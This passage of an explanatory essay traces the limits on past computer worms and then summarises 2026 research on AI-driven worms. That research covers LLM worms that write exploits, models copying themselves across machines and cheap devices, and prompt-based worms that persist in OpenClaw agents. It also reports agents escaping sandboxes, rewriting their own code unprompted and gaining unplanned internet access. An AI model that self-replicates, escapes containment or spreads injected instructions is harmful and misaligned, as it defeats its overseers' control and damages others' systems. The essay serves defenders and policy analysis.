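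Large outbreaks have disadvantages for a criminal business. Halstead and Righetti point out that negotiating ransoms with thousands of small victims takes more work than with a few rich ones. Outbreaks also attract governments' attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident.

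Worms also appear to have become harder to make. Halstead and Righetti cite a study by Calleja and colleagues, who estimated from the code of malicious programs that the average labour needed to write one rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU had taken about two person-weeks and Sasser two person-months, while Halstead and Righetti think the components of WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of state-level skill. Criminals may have written longer programs partly to do more things, and not only to get past better defences, which weakens the rising average as evidence that worms became harder to make.

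The leak of EternalBlue in 2017 provided a partial test of the two explanations. Worms returned once attackers had an exploit that could get past defences, as expected if defences had been holding them back. Some criminals also used the exploit without starting a conspicuous outbreak, which fits the explanation that they preferred quiet attacks. Before WannaCry appeared, they were already using EternalBlue to install Adylkuzz, a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Adylkuzz also blocked the file-sharing connection it had used to enter, which kept other attackers out.

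Both explanations are therefore probably right, but for different attackers. Better defences stopped most hobbyists, while many capable criminals had better ways to make money. The reforms did not rule out major worms. Conficker appeared more than four years after Service Pack 2.

### Why Slammer's lessons did not prevent WannaCry

Slammer had shown the danger of leaving a critical patch uninstalled for six months. In March and April 2017 NHS Digital, which ran the English health service's computer systems, told hospitals to install the patch that would have protected them from WannaCry, but many did not install it.

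GAO had found in 1989 that some managers left fixes uninstalled through neglect or lack of expertise, while others feared that new versions would contain errors. That fear was still reasonable. Jenkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 50 administrators estimated on average that 8.6 percent of patches caused a failure. If each monthly update carries that risk, an administrator who installs them all has about a 66 percent chance of at least one failure in a year. Major worm outbreaks are much less common, so administrators are more familiar with the problems caused by patching than with those caused by delay.

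Microsoft's mistakes had taught administrators to be wary of its patches. Its first patch for the flaw that Code Red exploited was faulty. Most people installed a second version that mostly worked, and few bothered with the third, which fixed the remaining problem.

The defaults in Service Pack 2 were also less useful inside large organisations, where administrators often delay automatic updates to test them and leave file sharing open between office computers because employees need it. WannaCry and NotPetya spread through such connections. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme now recommends installing patches within two weeks. A hospital that had done so would have been protected about six weeks before WannaCry arrived, but patching would not have stopped NotPetya from spreading with stolen passwords.

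### Changes after WannaCry and NotPetya

From October 2017, new installations of Windows 10 left out the server part of the old file-sharing protocol that EternalBlue attacked. Microsoft had planned this before WannaCry, so the outbreak was not the only reason. Removing the protocol protects against its undiscovered flaws as well as the known ones. But some old factory and hospital equipment still needs the protocol, and such equipment can remain in use for decades.

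In England, the government promised £150 million over three years for the health service's computer security and paid for hospitals to move to Windows 10. Hospitals also had to assess themselves against new data security standards. How much these reforms helped is hard to measure, because no comparable worm has tested them. Newer computers in hospitals could not have prevented the 2024 attack on Synnovis, one of their suppliers.

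In November 2017, the White House responded to criticism of the NSA by publishing rules for deciding when to keep a software vulnerability secret. Officials from several agencies weigh its value for spying against the danger of leaving the public exposed. An earlier, mostly secret version of this process existed while the NSA was keeping EternalBlue. Outsiders can now criticise the rules, but they still can't check most of the decisions. The government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year but didn't report how many it had kept.

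### Insurance and the war exclusions

NotPetya also led to a dispute about who should pay for recovery. The food company Mondelez claimed $100 million under a property policy from the insurer Zurich, which refused to pay because the policy excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Mondelez sued in 2018, and the companies settled four years later on undisclosed terms.

In Merck's case, over losses it put at $1.4 billion, a New Jersey court ruled in December 2021 that a similar exclusion referred to traditional armed conflict and did not cover NotPetya. Merck's lawyers had argued that insurers knew about state-backed hacking and could have changed the wording to exclude it. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case.

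In August 2022 Lloyd's of London told its members that their standalone cyber policies must exclude war and the most serious state-backed attacks, including those that significantly impair a country's ability to function. The requirement applied to policies starting or renewing from 31 March 2023.

Insurers had good reason to limit this risk. A fire usually damages one customer's factory, but a worm can damage thousands of customers' computers on the same day, and an insurer might not have enough money to pay them all. But the exclusions make recovery harder in the outbreaks where companies most need help. They also make attribution matter financially. Governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and a company waiting that long for an insurer's decision might run out of cash.

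### Reversals since 2025

Microsoft's safer defaults have lasted partly because nobody has to renew them. Public institutions need money and political support every year, and several in the United States lost some of both in 2025.

The Cyber Safety Review Board began investigating major computer security failures in 2022, much as accident investigators examine plane crashes. No worm prompted its creation, but it could have provided the kind of detailed public account that NotPetya never received. Twenty-two years after Gates's memo, in 2024, the board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

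CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost about a third of its staff during 2025. It still published an alert about the Shai-Hulud worm that September, but an alert requires far fewer people than helping hundreds of organisations rebuild at once. No outbreak has tested whether CISA could still help on that scale.

The public list of known vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, also came close to losing its funding. Since 1999 it has given each flaw a number so that vendors, researchers and administrators know they are discussing the same one. The nonprofit MITRE runs the list with money from the US government. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months, to March 2026, and the list continued without interruption. Some members of the list's board announced a foundation to make the list less dependent on one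 government. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025, but it also draws on the American list.

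## Which of these limits hold against AI-driven worms and agents

Patch schedules, emergency teams and numbered lists of vulnerabilities work best when one flaw threatens many machines. They would help less against a worm that looked for a different flaw in each machine. Researchers built such a worm in 2026 and released it on an isolated network. Their results and those of several related experiments show which of the earlier worms' limits AI could remove.

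### A worm that devises its own attacks

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested a worm that uses an open-weight language model to examine each machine, choose an attack and write the code for it. They used a model from 2025 without retraining it, and added software that kept notes for the model and handled routine steps. They have withheld details that would help someone rebuild the worm.

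The test network had 33 virtual machines, which ran many versions of Linux and Windows and stood in for servers, office computers and small internet-connected devices. The researchers gave every machine at least one vulnerability. No machine ran software to detect or block attacks, and each could reach all the others. The team ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting from one infected machine and leaving the worm alone for a week.

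On average, the worm identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8 percent of the network. (Guan and colleagues also say that it exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but 23.1 is 70 percent of 33. The higher figure is the share of identified vulnerabilities that it exploited.)

The mix of operating systems that Dan Geer recommended would therefore provide much less protection against this worm than against Slammer. It would still provide some, because the worm did worse against Windows and unfamiliar web applications than against familiar Linux services, and every copy shared these weaknesses because they all used the same model.

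The results are weaker evidence about networks where most machines have no usable flaw. Slammer could search 57,000 addresses for each victim and still spread quickly because it made thousands of attempts a second. Guan's worm needed hundreds of calls to its language model for each target. If only one machine in ten had a flaw the worm could use, and it spent as long on each of the other nine, it would spread about ten times more slowly.

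### New flaws and repeated attempts

A worm with fixed code can use only the flaws its author chose, so patching those flaws stops it. Guan and colleagues tested whether this still holds by adding three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm read public information about the flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three, that information included instructions for exploiting the flaw, so the test shows that the worm could apply new instructions but doesn't show that it could discover new flaws.

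Even that ability would leave defenders much less time to patch. At the patching rate in Verizon's figures, 92 percent of machines are still exposed after a week, compared with about 48 percent after 59 days, the time defenders had before WannaCry.

The worm made many mistakes. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, puts the overall success rate of a full attack at about 37 percent. Most failed exploits contained faulty code, even though the worm had picked a suitable method. But different copies kept trying. If every attempt had an independent 37 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

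1 − 0.63^n

which is 90 percent after five attempts. The worm reached only 62 percent of the network, so some machines must have been much harder for it than others.

Mistakes are therefore a weaker limit on this worm than on Code Red, whose first version repeated the same error on every machine. Guan's worm also sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, without being told to. The researchers expected that software on an infected machine might not contain the worm, so they put their barriers outside the virtual machines. They also checked each machine independently, because the worm could have altered its own logs.

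This makes the worm harder to understand than one with fixed code, but not impossible. Each copy starts with the same model and surrounding software and keeps its observations as text, which may be easier to read than machine code. The worm also left recognisable patterns in network traffic, although Guan and colleagues deliberately did not try to hide it and warn that a real attacker could.

### How slowly the worm spread

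The worm took about five days to spread from one machine to 16, half the network. That is four doublings, so its average doubling time was about 30 hours, compared with 8.5 seconds for Slammer.

That difference matters because defenders can stop an outbreak by removing infected machines faster than the worm adds new ones. In the epidemic model, infections grow at the rate K − δ, where δ is now the rate at which defenders disconnect or clean infected machines. Growth stops when defenders remove the average infected machine in less than 1/K, or about 1.44 doubling times. That limit is 12 seconds for Slammer, under two hours for WannaCry (at the 1.2-hour doubling time that Halstead and Righetti assumed), and about 43 hours for Guan's worm. A competent IT department could meet the 43-hour limit if it noticed the outbreak, but staff would also have to close the flaws on each machine, or surviving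 copies could infect it again.

The 30-hour doubling time is a poor guide to how fast a larger outbreak would grow. The number of infections at first grew roughly linearly, not exponentially, perhaps because all the copies shared a limited supply of computing power. If infections doubled every 30 hours, the worm would reach WannaCry's 230,000 machines in 22 days. If it kept adding machines at the average rate of its first five days, it would take about 190 years.

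Guan's worm also needs powerful chips. Its model runs on a graphics processor (GPU) of a kind found mainly in data centres and research clusters, and only five of the 33 machines represented computers with one. Infected machines without a GPU send their queries to those that have one. Because the researchers had too few GPUs, the main runs used a shared pool instead of having the worm set up its model on each victim. In a separate test with real GPUs, the worm set up its model in 22 of 32 attempts.

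Guan and colleagues emphasise that removing any single machine would not stop the worm. But if a defender disconnected every infected GPU machine, the other copies would have no model to use unless they could reach one outside the network. Most organisations have few enough GPU machines to watch them closely.

### Copying the model itself

In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research published a faster demonstration. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight model one prompt on a computer in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same to a machine in Finland. The copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine.

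If every copy had kept producing others at that pace, infections would have doubled in less than an hour, about as fast as WannaCry, which was assumed to double every 1.2 hours. But the researchers had made the task easy by giving each target a single simple flaw and no other defences, and by telling each copy where to find its next target.

Success rates rose quickly between generations of models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy in 6 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33 percent of attempts. These closed models copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own parameters. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU, also succeeded in 33 percent of attempts.

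These rates leave out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate across all runs was only 15 percent. Refusals hinder misuse of a company's model, but an attacker who controls an open-weight model can try to bypass or remove them.

Models are also much larger than Slammer, which fit in 404 bytes. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argued that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Sending 54 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes only about seven minutes, though, so a model's size helps defenders who monitor their traffic more than it slows the worm.

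### Small models on household devices

An AI-driven worm might soon be able to run without data-centre chips. In a report for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models on cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes two other tests from the report. In one, 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each together ran a model with 26 billion parameters. In the other, a stronger model, GLM-5.2, spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The devices' debugging connections required no password, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit. They write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

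Small models could already do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that if small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Models also did better when they kept notes from earlier attempts. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate at setting up devices rose from about 45 to 84 percent. A worm that kept such notes could improve as it spread, which Slammer could not do.

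It would be very slow. The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes. Red Code estimates that preparing a device would take the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days.

With a doubling time of three days, a worm would take 60 days to grow from one device to a million. That would leave enough time for an organised response, but Conficker kept growing for two years after Microsoft released a patch, so having time does not guarantee recovery. Owners of TV boxes are even less likely to notice an infection, and some manufacturers may never supply a patch. Internet providers could look for unusually large transfers and quarantine infected devices, as Red Code suggests, but clean-up efforts through providers had no visible effect on Conficker.

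### Worms made of text

Some worms could spread between AI agents as written instructions, without copying a model or exploiting a conventional software flaw. An agent is a program in which a language model reads messages and uses tools for its owner. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested such a worm on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. An agent that accepted the instructions saved them in its settings, followed them each time it restarted and passed them on to other agents in shared chats.

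The worm succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials across five language models. Its success rate was highest, at 82 percent, when it spread through OpenClaw's marketplace for add-ons. An adapted version had similar success against another agent, Hermes, so the weakness is not specific to one product. Unlike Slammer, which was removed by restarting the machine, this worm runs again when an infected agent restarts.

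Zhang and colleagues found that when agents passed the worm along as text, it spread through at most five agents in a row, because their language models gradually changed the wording. The worm avoided this unplanned limit and copied itself most reliably when agents fetched its instructions from a web address or the marketplace, but whoever runs the site can delete those instructions, as GitHub did with packages infected by Shai-Hulud.

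Basic isolation also worked. OpenClaw's own sandbox, which restricts what an agent can do to its computer, stopped the worm completely. But none of the observed deployments had switched on the controls that would have broken the worm's cycle. As with Microsoft's patches, a working defence was available but most users had not applied it.

*Personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that the text files that define an OpenClaw agent take up only about 50 kilobytes, about a millionth of the size of the 27-billion-parameter model. An agent could copy those files to another computer without moving a model. The copy would still need a model to run, and if a company supplies that model, the company can cut off the copy's access.

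### Agents that left their test environments

Agents have already reached systems their developers did not intend them to reach. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox, though it did not copy itself. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that by December 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

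OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

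This is a far better control point than WannaCry's kill switch, because the company built it deliberately and can test it in advance. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. Marcus Hutchins noticed WannaCry five and a half hours after it began to spread, and an agent that does not crash anything could go unnoticed for longer. Stopping the model also does not repair the systems it has entered. Their owners still have to find out what it changed, and they may not know anyone was running a test.

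The control also works only while the model runs on its developer's computers. No company can switch off Guan's worm by closing an account, because the worm runs an open-weight model on machines it has taken over.

### Ordinary worms written with AI

AI could also help people write ordinary worms that contain no language model. These would be as fast as earlier worms, and their creators could use AI to find mistakes before release. Halstead and Righetti studied this danger in a GovAI survey that ran from July 2025 to January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round.

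The survey asked respondents to compare a world with no further progress in AI with one in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone with AI's help, could develop an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue in three months of full-time work. The default scenario assumed that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

Under this condition, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all data-damaging worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Respondents generally thought that keeping the models closed with safeguards, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk. They disagreed widely about by how much, and some doubted that four months would be long enough.

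The sample is too small for precise estimates, and respondents had read a draft of Halstead and Righetti's analysis, which may have made their answers more alike. The result is better evidence that informed people expect a large increase than of how large it will be.

The median expert predicted that AI would reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster said 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative. They do not think AI has met their condition, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would meet it. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue, powerful exploits may not stay scarce much longer.

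### Payloads and backups

None of the published experiments tested whether an AI-driven worm could destroy an organisation's data. But Guan's worm had full control of 70 percent of the machines, and NotPetya used that kind of access to stop computers from starting. The researchers chose a mild payload, as Morris had.

An AI-driven worm faces one new limit on destroying its hosts immediately, because it needs some of them to run its model. If the rough figure of 43 hours is right, a payload that disabled the average machine sooner would stop the worm from growing. Witty, by contrast, could damage disks from its first minutes without noticeably slowing its spread. An attacker could avoid the problem by delaying the damage or sparing the machines with GPUs, so this limit mainly gives defenders time.

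Offline backups are the most dependable of the old limits. No program, however capable, can erase an unplugged disk, but companies have to connect their backup disks to update them. If a company rotates four disks weekly, a worm that stays hidden for a month will be on the network when each disk is connected. It could damage the copies or let the company save altered data over good data. A worm that spreads slowly and stays hidden is therefore more dangerous to backups than one that spreads fast and is soon noticed, and companies need to keep some copies for much longer than a month.

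The old limits affect an ordinary worm written with AI and an AI-driven worm differently:

| Limit on past worms | Ordinary worm written with AI | AI-driven worm |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform targets | Each exploit still works only on certain software | Much weaker, since it can attack varied machines |
| Fixed code | One patch or filter can still protect many machines | Weaker, since each copy can use different flaws |
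| Author's mistakes | Probably fewer | Frequent, but other copies can try again |
| Single control point | Unlikely if the author is careful | Absent if it carries an open-weight model, present if it needs an outside service |
| Mild payload | Depends on the attacker | Depends on the attacker, but some hosts must keep running |
| Offline copies | Hold | Hold, if some copies are older than the infection |
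| Spread in current evidence | As fast as past worms | About an hour per machine when the task is easy, otherwise days |

No published experiment has combined the speed of Slammer with the adaptability of Guan's worm.

### Whether ordinary defences are enough

Guan and colleagues conclude that adaptive worms are a new kind of threat, because patching a fixed set of flaws no longer stops them. They also argue that the economics favour the attacker, since a worm that runs on hijacked computers costs nothing extra per victim. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

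Hutchins is much less worried. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, September 2026), he points out that automated attacks have been normal for decades and that language models are slow. WannaCry, he writes, could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. He sees little sign that most criminals are adopting AI, which he attributes to their existing success with cheaper tools.

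The defences he recommends do not depend on who or what is attacking. Companies can store passwords where an intruder cannot extract them, give each computer a different administrator password and block most connections between office machines. Their systems can also disconnect a computer automatically when they detect password theft on it. A company can quickly reconnect a machine it has cut off by mistake, but it can't undo a successful ransomware attack. These measures would have made it much harder for NotPetya to spread through Maersk. Guan and colleagues recommend similar barriers.

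Hutchins doubts that companies can rely on AI to fight AI. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine or account they controlled. An AI system that spots an intruder in a second is little help if the company then takes half an hour to act. Clark, writing in Import AI, is more hopeful and suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet, like white blood cells. Nobody has shown that such agents would work across the internet, and they could make mistakes on other people's machines.

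Some of Hutchins's evidence is selective. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accepts his advice but objects that he trusts CrowdStrike's 29-minute average while dismissing its finding, from the same data, that AI-using attackers carried out 89 percent more attacks. CNN also reported that a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used several AI tools to hack more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who used its models to work faster and more widely with fewer resources. Neither report shows how common such attacks are, so Hutchins could still be right about most criminals.

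Newer results have made another part of his case out of date. He cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos took over a deliberately vulnerable network in only three of ten attempts, at what he calculates as $8,000 to $42,000 per success. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The builders of this network had hardened it and had not planted a way in.

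Careful configuration alone is therefore no longer a reliable defence against the best models. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error had given them extra access, and no defenders were active. The test did not show whether automatic disconnection would have stopped the models. Hutchins's advice may still be the best available, though his reasons for calm are weaker than they were in September.

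Guan and colleagues suggest that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own systems first. That helps most where someone installs the fixes. A software company can use AI to write a patch in an hour, but a hospital may still need weeks to test it, and a forgotten TV box may never receive it. This could widen the gap between well-run systems and the neglected ones that worms have always depended on.

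### Harm that a backup cannot undo

An agent can do lasting harm without damaging a computer. Suppose someone takes control of an agent that has access to a company's email, customer records and bank account. The agent could send confidential files to a rival or pay a false invoice. Afterwards every machine would still work and every file would be intact, so the company would have nothing to restore and, by the measure used for NotPetya, would have lost no data.

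Some of these harms can be reversed in other ways. A bank may recover a payment if the company reports it quickly, and staff can replace a stolen password. But nobody can make people forget a published medical record. Hutchins cites CrowdStrike's fastest recorded intruder, which began copying data out within four minutes, so even a quick response may come too late to keep data secret.

When an agent works under a legitimate account, its actions can also be hard to separate from its owner's. If it made 100,000 changes to a database in a month and 1,000 were wrong, restoring a backup from before that month would remove the errors but also undo 99,000 correct changes. Reversing only the wrong changes would be better, but the company would need a reliable record of what the agent did, stored where the agent could not alter it.
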